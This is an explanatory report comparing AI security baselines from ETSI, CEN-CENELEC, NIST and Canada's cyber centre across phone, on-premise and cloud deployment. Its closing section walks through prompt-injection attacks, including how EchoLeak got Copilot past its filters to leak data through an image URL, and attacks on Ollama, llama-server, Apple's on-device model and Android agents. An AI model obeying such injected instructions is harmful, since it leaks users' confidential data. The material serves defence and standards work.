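# Technology-neutral security requirements for AI on devices, on an organisation's own servers and in the cloud

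## What are on-device, on-premise and cloud AI, and what is a technology-neutral requirement?

An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a design that specifies how software calculates with them. The same model can run on a phone, on a server in a company's own building or in a cloud provider's data centre. Its answers will be much the same in each place, but its security will differ because different people can touch the machine, change the software and send requests. Standards bodies nevertheless write single sets of security requirements that apply wherever the AI runs. One example is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard. Such a set has to rely largely on technology-neutral requirements, which state the result to achieve and leave the technical means open.

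### Three questions about where a model runs

A deployment environment is the place where a model runs. Environments differ in who holds the hardware, who administers the software, and who can send requests. On-device AI runs on equipment with the user or in the field, such as a phone, a car or a sensor. On-premise AI runs on servers controlled by the organisation that uses it. Cloud-hosted AI runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it over a network.

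Suppose a law firm wants an AI assistant that summarises case files. It could install the assistant on its lawyers' phones, run it on a server in its office, or rent it from a cloud provider.

| | On the lawyers' phones | On the firm's server | In a provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware? | Each lawyer, or whoever finds or steals the phone | The firm | The provider |
| Who administers the software? | The phone maker and the app's developer, through updates; also the firm, if it manages the phones | The firm's IT staff | The provider, except for settings it leaves to the firm |
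| Who can send requests? | Whoever can unlock the phone, and any app with permission | Staff on the firm's network | Anyone with a valid account or access key, from anywhere |

These are typical answers, and many products differ from them. In guidance that took effect in July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes "edge AI" as AI that does its computation on or near the device where the data originate. The Centre notes that these systems are often hybrids, in which the device processes data locally but depends on the cloud for model updates, for monitoring or as a fallback.

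The most familiar hybrid is a phone that passes its harder requests to a server. In June 2026 Apple described a family of five models behind its assistant features. Two run on the device, one with 3 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and one with 20 billion. The other three run on servers, and the most capable, which handles complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, runs in Google's data centres. For that model, the three questions have different answers, because Google holds the hardware, Apple administers the software, and the requests come from people with Apple devices. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software, and its devices will trust only software that it has cryptographically approved. Calling this arrangement "cloud" is correct but gives a security engineer little information. A hybrid needs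 a separate set of answers for each part, and someone also has to secure the connection between the parts.

### What needs protecting, and from how close

Five things are worth protecting in nearly every AI system.

- The weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who has them along with the model's design can run a copy.
- The training data may include personal records or trade secrets. They usually stay behind when the model ships, but traces can leak: in a model inversion attack, someone infers sensitive training data by studying the model's outputs.
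- Prompts and user data include whatever people type or upload, and also the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model.
- Outputs can be confidential in their own right, and other software may act on them.
- Availability means that the system answers when someone needs it. An assistant that runs entirely on a phone survives a lost connection, and a cloud assistant does not.

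An attacker who alters a model or its settings may do more harm than one who copies them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of an attacker raising the alarm threshold of a rule-based safety system from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. The alarm no longer works, even though nothing has leaked. A model with published weights therefore still needs protection against tampering.

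How much an attacker can do depends heavily on whether they can only query the model or can also read its files. A patient attacker with query access can learn a lot by sending inputs and reading the outputs, and may collect enough of them to train an imitation. But if the requests pass through a point that the operator controls, the operator can count, log or slow them, or close the account. ETSI asks for such controls where a developer offers outside customers an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), and gives rate limiting as its example.

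An attacker with file access can take the model itself. At four bits per number, 20 billion numbers take up about 10 gigabytes, so the file is quick to copy and fits on a memory stick. Once it is stolen, nobody can recall it. The attacker can run the copy on their own machine, with no logs or rate limits and without any filters the operator had added. They can also calculate exactly how a small change to an input shifts the output, which makes it much easier to craft inputs that fool the model. They can then try those inputs on every other copy in use.

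In the cloud, these two kinds of access normally belong to different people. Customers send queries, and only some of the provider's staff can access the files. The law firm's basement server has a similar division between lawyers and IT staff, although if an outside developer supplied the model, that developer has now given the file to a customer. On a phone, the two kinds of access are much less separate. The owner sees only an assistant that answers questions, but Apple stores its entire 20-billion-parameter model in the device's flash storage and loads parts of it into working memory as needed. Encryption and the phone's operating system keep the owner from accessing the file. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore advises operators to bind a model's encryption to the individual device where feasible, so that a copied file is useless elsewhere unless the key has also left the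 device.

### Requirement, control, baseline, overlay

"Protect confidential weights" is a requirement, while "encrypt the weights with AES-256" is a control, a specific measure that helps to meet it. (AES-256 is a widely used encryption standard with a 256-bit key.) This distinction follows *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that federal agencies have to use. In the catalogue, requirements come from laws, policies and the needs of people with a stake in a system, and organisations select controls to meet those requirements.

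A developer can carry out a control without meeting the requirement behind it. For example, a developer could encrypt the weights with AES-256 but store the key in the next folder, which would leave the weights unprotected. Even if the key is well guarded, the software that runs the model ordinarily has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so encrypting the stored file does not protect them from someone who can read the machine's memory. Conversely, a laboratory that keeps its weights on a disconnected computer in a guarded room may meet the requirement without encrypting anything.

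NIST's own controls are less specific than the AES-256 example. One requires the organisation to allocate enough storage for its audit records, and leaves a blank for the organisation's own rules on how long to keep them. NIST says it also made the controls "more outcome-based" in the current revision by deleting the words that said whether the information system or the organisation had to satisfy each one. This makes the controls easier to apply to unfamiliar kinds of system, but somebody else then has to decide who must satisfy each control, which can be the hardest part for a model that runs on other people's phones.

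A baseline is the minimum set of security requirements that every system in scope must meet. NIST instead uses the word for a starting selection of controls, and publishes three security baselines for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a general catalogue of requirements to one kind of system or setting. For example, a baseline for all AI systems could include "Protect confidential weights". An overlay for phones might then require that the encryption key never leave the device, and an overlay for the cloud might require that one customer's software be unable to read another's memory. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists "environments of operation" among the subjects an overlay can address.

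### Where technology neutrality comes from

Lawmakers took up the idea because computing kept changing faster than they could rewrite the rules. Reed (2007), in *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, finds the term in EU legislative documents from July 1998 about protecting minors from online content. It appeared again that October in connection with electronic money. The European Commission's 1999 review of communications law then made neutrality one of five principles for regulation. Reed defines neutral legislation as legislation that sets objectives without imposing or favouring a particular type of technology. American regulators use a similar approach, the performance standard, which specifies an output instead of a component. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) cites a US order that reaffirms the government's preference for such standards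 where feasible.

People who recommend technology neutrality agree less than they appear to. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, complains that they use the word in "a number of divergent senses". A review of his later work in the online law journal Jotwell distinguishes two of them. A rule can be indifferent to technology, meaning that its text applies equally well whatever tool someone uses. Or the lawmaker can aim not to discriminate, so that the rules treat technologies even-handedly and keep working when new ones arrive. A reader can largely check for indifference from the text alone, but whether rules discriminate depends on what happens when people try to comply.

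In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) treats neutrality as a matter of degree and mainly considers how abstract a law on information and communications technology (ICT) should be. Koops argues that legislation should be abstract enough to last as technology changes, but specific enough that people can tell what it requires of them. The right balance depends on the goal of the rule, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation.

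In security catalogues, the reason for neutrality is more practical. NIST wrote one set of controls for cloud systems, mobile phones, industrial machinery and weapons, and describes them as neutral towards technology "with few exceptions". It adds that organisations still have to understand their technology for the controls to be relevant, since neutral does not mean "unaware", and that they should analyse whether each control applies to their technologies and environments.

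### Neutral wording and neutral effect

A requirement can be technology-neutral in its wording and still be easy to meet in one place and impossible in another. For example, a cloud provider can meet the requirement "The operator shall limit how many requests any one person can send to the model" with a counter on each account. If the model runs offline on a phone, the counter has to be on the phone too, where a determined owner may be able to reset it, and an owner who has copied the weights can run the model without the counter. The requirement "The user's documents shall not be readable by any other company" is easier to meet on the phone. An assistant that works entirely there needs little extra effort, while a cloud provider has to find a way to compute on documents that its own administrators cannot read, for instance with special hardware.

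Apple's move into Google's data centres shows, at least by Apple's own account, that the same requirements can hold across different technology. Apple states that its five core requirements for the service "remain exactly the same". Among them, servers must keep no user data after answering a request, no administrator may have privileged access to a running machine, and outside researchers must be able to verify the privacy promises. The new implementation uses Intel and NVIDIA processors and a Google security chip, where Apple had used its own silicon. The case is limited evidence for two reasons. Apple announced that the service would reach the complete set of protections only gradually, during a preview period over the summer. The requirements also moved from one data centre to another, which is a much smaller change than moving from a data centre to a phone.

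Reed studied four EU directives, on data protection, databases, electronic signatures and electronic money. He judged that their drafters had largely kept the wording neutral, but the laws still dated badly. Reed attributes this to an unnoticed assumption in each directive about how people would use the technology, which he calls an embedded business model. In three of the four, the assumption was partly about where things are located or who does the work, and phones, office servers and clouds differ on both points.

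The electronic money directive covered value "stored on an electronic device", because its drafters imagined customers holding digital coins, for example on a chip card. PayPal, which became the largest non-bank payment service, instead kept balances in its own central accounts and moved money by changing the entries. The data protection directive restricted the transfer of personal data to countries with weak protection, on the assumption that using data means having a copy. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that putting personal data on a web page did not transfer them to the people abroad who could read it. Reed reasoned that, if this was right, a company could escape the restriction by keeping its data on a server in Europe and letting a contractor elsewhere work on them remotely. Similarly, a rule about who may receive a copy of an AI model does not cover people who only query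 it.

The signatures directive assumed that the company issuing a digital certificate would check the holder's identity, and made that company liable for identity errors. In practice, employers and trade associations came to do the checks, so the liability fell on a company that no longer did them.

### The case for and against

Two strong arguments support technology-neutral requirements. First, a requirement that specifies a result can outlast the product or algorithm that currently achieves it, whereas one that prescribes AES-256 will need amending when a better algorithm appears. Second, a neutral requirement does not force organisations to buy from a particular supplier. In AI security, neutrality also lets an organisation with a hybrid product work from one document.

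Technology-neutral requirements are usually criticised as vague. A company that has to install a certain component knows what to do, but given a performance standard, it may have to guess which technology would satisfy it. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* notes that small firms find this hardest. Some regulators respond by listing examples of technologies that comply. However, Reed (2010) argues in *How to Make Bad Law* that the certainty promised by precise rules "may be illusory". For example, the developer who keeps the key in the next folder has followed a precise rule without securing the data.

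Hidden assumptions are the more serious objection for rules that have to cover several environments. Examples will not remove these assumptions, and may reinforce them if every example comes from the cloud. Drafters can at least state an assumption explicitly. ETSI's provision on rate limits applies only "if a Developer offers an API", which makes it clear that the provision does not protect a model whose file an attacker already has.

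Hildebrandt (2013) and a co-author go further and argue that technology-neutral law needs technology-specific law to compensate for it. Koops proposes a similar arrangement for the sake of legal certainty, in which lawmakers combine abstract and concrete rules on several levels and evaluate them periodically. A security baseline with overlays has much the same structure. The requirement to protect confidential weights can stay the same for years, while the overlay for phones changes whenever someone finds a new way to extract the key.

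## What do the main AI security baselines require, and how do they handle the place of deployment?

Anyone who writes common security requirements for AI must decide who will work out the differences between a phone, an office server and a cloud. ETSI has written one neutral standard for every environment and leaves that job to the organisations that apply it. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards organisations, are drafting a procedure in which each provider examines its own environment. NIST plans to add overlays for AI to its general catalogue. Canada has published general advice on AI security and a supplement for AI on devices.

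### One neutral text

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, began as British government policy. From May to August 2024, the UK government invited comments on a voluntary code for AI security, which it planned to turn into an international standard. The plan was endorsed by 80% of respondents, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January. ETSI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards. ETSI kept most of the Code's wording, so an organisation that already follows the Code should need to do little more to meet the standard.

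The standard consists of 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life. The table gives one requirement from each principle.

| Phase | Principle | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Train staff in AI security according to their roles |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Build the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures |
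| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Address the risks that arise when a setting changes |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Where human oversight serves to reduce a risk, build the technical means for it |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Keep an inventory of assets and of how they depend on each other |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Keep development and model tuning in dedicated environments |
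| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Re-run evaluations on a released model before using it |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Test the security of every system before release |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | Tell users where and how the system will use, access and store their data |
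| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates | Supply security updates where possible |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Delete data and configuration details securely when retiring a system |

Of the 72 numbered provisions in the principles, 49 use "shall", which marks a requirement, and the other 23 use only "should", which marks a recommendation. Many of the requirements call for a process or a document, such as a training programme, an inventory, an incident plan or an audit trail. An organisation can produce these wherever its model runs, which helps to explain how one text can cover every environment. Where ETSI asks for a technical result, it often leaves room for judgement. For example, protections for confidential weights have to be "proportionate", and operators may weigh the cost of a control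 against their own tolerance for risk, so two operators can both follow the standard with quite different controls.

ETSI assigns responsibility by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators deploy or maintain it. Data Custodians control who may use the data and keep the data accurate. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and Affected Entities are people and technologies that it may affect even if they never interact with it. One organisation can hold several roles. For most principles, ETSI names Developers and System Operators as primarily responsible, sometimes with Data Custodians.

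These roles depend on what an organisation does with the AI, and hardly at all on where the AI runs. The UK government says an organisation that only uses other companies' AI components is likely to be a System Operator. The law firm would therefore probably have this role whether it put its AI assistant on phones, on its own server or in a cloud. The cloud provider might well be a System Operator too, because ETSI includes businesses that deploy a model for others under contract. ETSI requires System Operators to keep logs, but does not specify how two of them should divide this work.

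None of the 72 provisions mentions a phone, a vehicle, a sensor or an on-premise server, and only two depend on how an organisation delivers the AI. One recommends ("should") that Developers and System Operators who use a cloud service make sure their contracts support compliance with the infrastructure requirements. It covers the contract, not the provider's machines. The other requires ("shall") Developers, but not System Operators, to protect any API they offer to outside customers. A company that sells access to someone else's unmodified model is a System Operator, so this provision does not literally apply to it, although another requires it to identify "appropriate measures" to secure its APIs.

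A text that names no environment can still contain an assumption about one, as Reed found in the EU directives. The UK government defined a System Operator as an organisation responsible for deploying AI "within their infrastructure". This definition suits a company with its own server, and a rented cloud might also qualify, but it fits less well when an app's supplier deploys AI on customers' phones. ETSI added "and/or its ongoing maintenance" to the definition, so a supplier that keeps its app up to date now fits much more easily.

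An advantage of a single text is that nobody has to classify a system before applying the requirements. The law firm could move its assistant from the basement to the cloud and still work from the same 72 provisions, but it would have to work out for itself what the move changes. ETSI requires an analysis of threats and gives data poisoning (planting malicious data in the training set), model inversion and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) as examples of attacks to consider. None of these requires physical access to the machine, so a team that analysed only these examples would overlook the risk of a stolen phone.

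ETSI provides more specific guidance in companion documents. TR 104 128, a technical report, gives examples of implementation, TS 104 216 explains how to assess whether a system conforms, and TS 104 033 deals with secure hardware. In its January 2026 announcement of the standard, ETSI (2026) also promised a report on generative AI, TR 104 159, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. That report will cover deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so it addresses a kind of AI rather than a place of deployment.

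### A neutral procedure

The draft European standard prEN 18282, from CEN-CENELEC, includes a separate step for the place of deployment. The European Commission requested the standard to support the cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, but providers can also apply it to other systems. The draft entered the enquiry stage in May 2026, during which national standards bodies comment and the text can still change. Publication is planned for January 2027.

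The draft addresses the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The provider works through a sequence of steps:

1. Determine the relevant circumstances: the operational context, the assets that need protection, and the "operating and deployment circumstances".
2. Identify vulnerabilities specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
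4. Decide which of the resulting risks are relevant, and which are acceptable.
5. Select and implement measures.
6. Test the system and document the results.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on recruiters' tablets. In the first step, it would record that the tablets leave the office, that some work offline and that each holds a copy of the model. Those facts would lead it to focus on lost tablets and late updates. A competitor offering the same ranking as a cloud service would follow the same steps but probably arrive at a different list. It might worry more about customers who submit thousands of invented CVs to learn how the model scores them. Both companies apply the same text, but the procedure requires them to examine where their software runs before they choose any measures.

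CEN-CENELEC groups its measures by type of attack: data poisoning, tampering with the model, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. For each type, it includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. "Control" here means limiting the damage over time, a narrower sense than in NIST's catalogue. A separate clause covers threats to generative AI. The testing rules include a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions matter when comparing environments, because an attacker can get at the model's files more easily in some than in others.

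If a standard technique is "not reasonably attainable" in a given environment, the draft also lets the provider use an alternative measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. For example, a small sensor may lack the memory for a defence that runs easily in a data centre, so its maker could choose a lighter one. This avoids imposing data-centre methods on every device, but it relies heavily on the provider's own reasoning. Two makers of similar sensors could justify different levels of protection, and a customer would have to read both justifications to compare them. The drafters intend to limit this with objective criteria for judging whether a solution achieves its goal.

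The harder problem is that conventional IT security is out of scope. CEN-CENELEC says that the ordinary requirements for computers and networks still apply, but leaves organisations to find them in other standards. This avoids writing the same rules twice. However, a phone, an office server and a cloud differ largely in conventional matters, such as who can open the case, who has an administrator's password and whether the disk is encrypted. A provider could follow the procedure, find that its main danger is a thief opening the device, and then have to look elsewhere for the remedy.

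The draft's definitions do not make clear whether they cover copying a model file from a tablet. CEN-CENELEC defines model theft as copying a model or its parameters, either through direct access or by sending inputs and observing the outputs, which would include copying the file from a tablet. It also classes model theft as a confidentiality attack, and in a note to that definition it says such attacks "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". A thief who reads the tablet's storage chip need not use any of these. The note seems to be written with attackers who send queries in mind, as most attackers of a cloud model must.

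The term "circumstances" raises a similar problem. CEN-CENELEC defines circumstances as short-term conditions and uses "environment" for lasting physical, digital and organisational factors. By these definitions, a week without a network connection is a circumstance, while recruiters' habit of carrying the tablets home is part of the environment. A provider who took the definition literally could leave the most important facts about deployment out of the step called "operating and deployment circumstances". These are drafting problems, and national bodies have a chance to correct them during the enquiry.

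### A catalogue with overlays

NIST also relies on ordinary IT security, but identifies the controls it expects an organisation to have already. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the security of AI systems as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure they run on. NIST therefore plans to keep its general catalogue, SP 800-53, and write overlays that contain only what AI adds.

NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the first of these overlays in January 2026. It covers predictive AI, which uses past data to forecast outcomes or classify cases. NIST assumes that the organisation has a working cybersecurity programme, that a failure of the AI system would have a moderate impact, and that the organisation has implemented NIST's baseline of controls for that level. An auditor can check the baseline control by control, which is harder with CEN-CENELEC's general reference to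 conventional security. But the assumption excludes many small firms, and a customer who rents a model cannot implement the baseline on the provider's machines. NIST has asked for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption.

NIST builds an overlay by mapping each attack in its own taxonomy of attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls that the moderate baseline already contains, and tailors the selection to particular uses. The outline covers 11 sample controls. Five are in the moderate baseline, and NIST adds advice about AI to them. The other six go beyond the baseline and include a control against exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), which NIST extends to information about the model.

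Two use cases guide the tailoring. In one, an organisation analyses proprietary sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, issues work orders automatically, and updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. In the other, an employer scans CVs submitted by the public, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the initial screening. Each use case covers both an on-premise model and a third party's model in the cloud. NIST merged four proposed use cases into these two, so any advice about where the model runs has to go into the text on individual controls, where NIST's template reserves a place for it.

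The control on least privilege, AC-06, shows how the tailoring works. Its general rule is that people and programs should have only the access they need for their tasks. NIST keeps this wording and adds a discussion of what it means for predictive AI. The organisation identifies the minimum access for users, services, models and pipelines (the automated steps that prepare data and train a model). NIST suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline, each service that answers requests and each agent that monitors the model. Each account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources, and NIST expects these permissions to change over the system's life.

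In the hiring example, the pipeline that retrains the model would need the results of past interviews, while the service that scores new candidates would not. If each had its own account, someone who stole the scoring service's credentials could not use them to read the interview results or corrupt the training data.

If the model runs on the employer's own server, the employer's IT staff can create all these accounts. If the model belongs to a cloud provider, the provider controls the identity of the scoring service, and the employer may control only the accounts that send CVs and receive scores. NIST's discussion of AC-06 does not make this distinction, and none of the 11 samples has separate instructions for on-premise and third-party models. For three of them, NIST assumes that the methods stay the same whether the organisation or an outside vendor developed the system, but that concerns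 who built the model, not where it runs.

NIST calls the samples illustrative, so the missing advice may still appear. NIST also lists 48 more controls that it might include, and that advice will be very important for some of them, such as automatic voltage control for power equipment and alarms for environmental conditions. The owner of a server room can install both, but a cloud customer can only ask whether the provider has done so.

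Neither use case puts the model on a phone, in a car or in a sensor. The equipment in the maintenance example has sensors, but the model that analyses their data runs on the organisation's premises or with a third party. The general catalogue covers mobile devices, but a security team would have to combine those controls with the overlay itself. NIST has divided its planned volumes by kind of AI and by role: predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents, and security for developers.

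By early December 2026, NIST had not published a draft overlay. It first aimed to issue one for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, according to its answers to common questions. The January outline moved the date to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026, and set 2027 as the target for finishing the series, if resources allow. The outline was still the latest document on the project's page, which was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026. An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the project's abbreviation changed from COSAiS to COSIS. NIST has not altered earlier documents, and the five proposed use cases still cover the same kinds of system.

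This design should work best for organisations that already use NIST's catalogue, such as federal agencies. They can extend their existing audits, and NIST can update one overlay without revising the whole catalogue. Other organisations have to read a general catalogue, a baseline, and an overlay for each kind of AI they run, which is a lot of reading. A neutral text can also apply to a new kind of AI on the day it appears, while users of a catalogue have to do their own tailoring until someone has written the overlay. The overlays will be optional, so two organisations could both follow the catalogue but differ in whether they apply the AI additions.

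### A general baseline with a supplement

Of these bodies, only the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has written separate AI guidance for one deployment environment. Its edge AI publication, ITSP.80.101, complements a general primer, *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*. Both have the same three pillars: protecting against adversaries who use AI, protecting AI systems, and protecting users and business processes. ITSP.80.101 refers to these pillars instead of the primer's action numbers because the Centre may revise the numbers. This keeps the two documents aligned, but readers have to match the individual pieces of advice themselves.

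The Centre justifies the supplement by arguing that edge AI can have a "materially different risk profile from cloud AI". It gives four reasons. Local processing can expose models and data to attackers, and offline operation can delay updates and oversight. Local processing also does not guarantee that data stay private, and autonomous systems may act faster than a human can intervene. The Centre says the difference is greatest where devices operate in untrusted surroundings or control physical systems.

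Much of the resulting advice would be equally sound in a data centre. Operators should keep an inventory of their AI, check where components come from, and avoid sharing passwords between programs. The additions that depend on the device are more distinctive:

- Protection has to keep working when the device cannot reach a security service in the cloud. The device should be able to isolate itself or enter a safe mode.
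- Devices with an intermittent connection should store their monitoring data and send them later. For specialists, the Centre adds that the device should sign its logs, which makes tampering detectable.
- The device should check digital signatures on models, settings and control logic before loading them, and use hardware protections where available.
- Operators should be able to wipe a lost or stolen device remotely and revoke its access at once. For retired devices, the Centre recommends cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key and leaves the stored data unreadable.
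- Operators should look for hidden data transfers, because many devices come with cloud services switched on by default.
- Where AI controls machinery, a safeguard that does not depend on the AI should stop it, such as an emergency stop or a valve that a spring returns to its safe position. People also need a way to shut the system down that does not require the AI's cooperation.

The last item goes beyond the usual scope of information security, because a manipulated factory controller can injure someone, while a stolen chatbot model is a commercial loss. ETSI asks for human oversight in general terms and requires systems to withstand failure, but readers of its standard would have to infer the need for the spring-return valve from those provisions.

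The supplement is also easier to act on than the other texts. The Centre advises small organisations and specialists separately. A small firm can start by turning on the antivirus software built into its devices and setting a few simple alerts, while a specialist defines normal behaviour for each class of device. The Centre suggests starting with a single device and asking what it decides on its own, which inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails, and what remains if the AI stops working. The supplement describes eight kinds of AI and ten kinds of operator, with example priorities for each operator. For instance, a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays should prioritise control over its data, monitoring of the model and protection against manipulated images.

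Some of this practical advice is less neutral because the Centre names specific products, giving Microsoft 365 Defender, Azure Sentinel and Elastic Cloud as examples of tools for small organisations. This helps readers decide what to buy, but the advice will date as the products change. The supplement is also much less strict than ETSI's standard. It recommends measures, often "where feasible" or "where possible", so an auditor would find it hard to say that an operator had failed to follow it.

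The Centre's supplement has a wide scope. It covers AI that runs near the source of the data as well as on the device itself, and its examples include industrial gateways and controllers. A server in a factory's back room that analyses video from the production line arguably qualifies, but it is also an on-premise server behind a locked door with an administrator, so advice about lost devices is of little use there. A hybrid product falls partly inside this scope and partly outside it. The Centre asks operators to record whether each system is fully local or shares its work with a cloud, so the records at least show which systems are hybrids.

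### Two incidents under the four designs

Suppose a thief steals a phone that contains a confidential model. Under ETSI's standard, the developer must already have put proportionate protections in place for the weights, and there must be a plan for handling incidents. But the provisions on disposal apply when an organisation decides to transfer or retire a model, so they do not cover theft. The standard does not prompt the operator to prepare a remote wipe, although a careful threat analysis should.

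Under the CEN-CENELEC draft, the provider should consider theft early, when it records that customers carry the model around. It may then find that encryption and remote wiping count as conventional security, and use another standard for them. A user of NIST's catalogue can apply general controls for mobile devices and stored data, but the outlined overlay gives no advice about model weights on a phone. Only the Canadian guidance directly tells the operator to wipe the phone and revoke its access.

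The results differ if an administrator at a cloud provider reads customers' prompts. The Canadian supplement is about devices, and its main relevant measures are to send data only to approved services, encrypt them in transit and send as little as possible. ETSI requires the System Operator to tell users how the system will use their data, including whether employees will review them, and recommends a suitable contract with the cloud provider. NIST's rule of least privilege applies directly to the administrator, but only if the cloud provider implements it. Under the CEN-CENELEC procedure, the provider would have to identify the threat for itself, as it would with the stolen phone.

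Organisations can also combine these texts. The Canadian Centre's recommended reading includes the UK Code, on which ETSI's standard is based. A company whose assistant runs partly on phones and partly in the cloud could apply the Code to the whole product and the Centre's guidance to the phones.

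## Which attacks work wherever the model runs?

A company that applies one set of security requirements to its whole product assumes that many of the dangers are the same on a phone and in a data centre. This is most plausible for attacks that exploit a weakness in the model, its training data or its file, because every copy has the same weakness. Prompt injection, data poisoning, malicious model files and adversarial examples are largely of this kind. The assumption is weaker when someone compresses a model to fit a smaller machine, because the compressed copy may behave differently from the one that passed the tests.

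### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as one sequence of text. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only work on. CEN-CENELEC calls an attack direct prompt injection if someone gives crafted instructions straight to the system, and indirect if they embed the instructions in data that the system processes later. An indirect attacker needs no account and no access to the machine. For example, the law firm's opponent in a lawsuit could hide instructions in a document. The firm's assistant would process them while summarising the case, whether it ran on a phone, on the firm's own server or in the cloud.

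In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a cloud assistant that can search a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a work matter, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. It then follows the instructions by adding an image to its answer and writing confidential information into the image's web address. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

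The researchers got past several Microsoft defences. They evaded the filter for injected instructions by wording the email as a request to a human reader, and they used a link format that a second filter failed to remove. The app loaded images only from approved sites, so they routed the image request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

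An assistant running on a laptop rather than in a data centre would have been just as vulnerable to this attack if it could read the same emails and load the same images. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes a similar leak in the desktop app of Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own computer. Hidden text on a web page caused the model to request an address that contained data from the user's documents. PromptArmor does not specify where the model ran in its test. It reported the flaws in December 2025 and published them in May 2026, after four follow-up messages went unanswered.

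A clearer self-hosted case is llama-server, which runs a model on the owner's machine and provides a chat page for it. Corona (2026) found in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* that a malicious link could open this page and submit a message as if the user had typed it. If the owner has let the model use tools, the attacker could run code or extract data, although by default the user must approve each use of a tool.

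On phones, RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports an attack on the small language model that Apple builds into its operating systems for apps to use. RSAC, the organisation behind a large security conference, used a string that looks like gibberish to people but makes the model carry out a task the attacker chooses. It also used a text feature for right-to-left scripts to disguise the output from Apple's filters. The attack succeeded on 76 of 100 random prompts. The test showed that the researchers could dictate the model's output. RSAC infers from this that an attacker might also reach data in apps that use the model, such as health records in a fitness app. Apple has since strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

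These cases involve different products, so they cannot show whether one location is safer than another. The Hacker News' *Open-Source Android AI Agents Could Let Invisible Screen Text Run Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tried the same trick on several models used in AI agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots. The researchers added text so faint that people would normally miss it. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it in all 20 trials, and a model with 9 billion parameters that runs on the phone read it in 18. Running the model on the phone therefore did little to prevent it from reading the hidden text, though reading an instruction is only the first step towards obeying it.

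Larger tests suggest that no current type of model is immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, some proprietary and some with published weights. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

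The participants could see the agent's conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually cannot, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

A firm cannot assume that a large cloud model will resist injection better than a small one. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

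Location matters more when someone has to fix the flaw. Microsoft could protect every Copilot customer at once, while Apple's users had to install an update. In November 2025, GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, fixed a flaw that let a logged-in user extract confidential information by hiding prompts in comments (GitLab, 2025). GitLab's hosted service already had the fix when the company announced it, but customers who ran the software themselves had to upgrade.

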